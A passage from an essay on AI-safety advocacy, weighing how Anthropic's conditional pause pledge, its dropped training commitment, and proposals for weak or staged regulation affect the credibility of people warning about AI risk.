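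The best test of sincerity is whether a speaker will give something up. The June statement was weak evidence by that measure, because Anthropic promised to act only if its competitors verifiably did too, under a system that nobody had built. It had also just abandoned a promise that would have required a sacrifice. In February, Nolan reports, the company dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". He may well have been right, but then the company should not have made the promise.

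People with nothing to sell are more credible when they warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers, which gave his warnings more weight than a chief executive's. Company heads largely failed to move conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. A campaign for a pause that relies on Anthropic for its evidence also draws opposition from Anthropic's critics.

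### The price of asking for too little

Kaplan's reversal shows that a modest commitment can also damage credibility. The original promise reassured people until it got in the company's way, and many of them will remember that when they hear the next promise.

Advocating weak laws can also damage credibility. If an advocate says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and then asks for quarterly reports on computing power, listeners may conclude that the warning was not serious. If forecasters are right that some proposed measures would delay dangerous capabilities by days or weeks, a government could adopt them and still suffer the accident they were supposed to prevent. Voters might blame the companies, but they might also decide that the people who had called the law a breakthrough did not know what they were talking about.

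Leicht's own programme is open to this objection. He would start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a market of independent auditors, and only then seek precise rules to fix the problems they find. He thinks governments could put the programme in place within months to years, and defends the slow start by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to act decisively. That is sensible if there are ten years to learn, but if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the auditors may still be building up their staff.

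Advocates could avoid both problems by presenting small measures as stages, as Scher and colleagues do when they begin with transparency and build up to a full halt. Small measures would then no longer contradict the advocates' grave warnings. But this approach also confirms opponents' claim that every reporting rule is the first step towards a ban. The Austrian experiment suggests that moderates gain most when they publicly reject the radicals. Amodei can do this honestly because he thinks a pause is a mistake, and so can Brendan Steinhauser, who wants something milder than the Sanders-Casar bill. Someone who supports a reporting rule today but hopes for a global halt later cannot honestly reject the radicals, and would lose far more credibility by pretending to than by asking for the halt.
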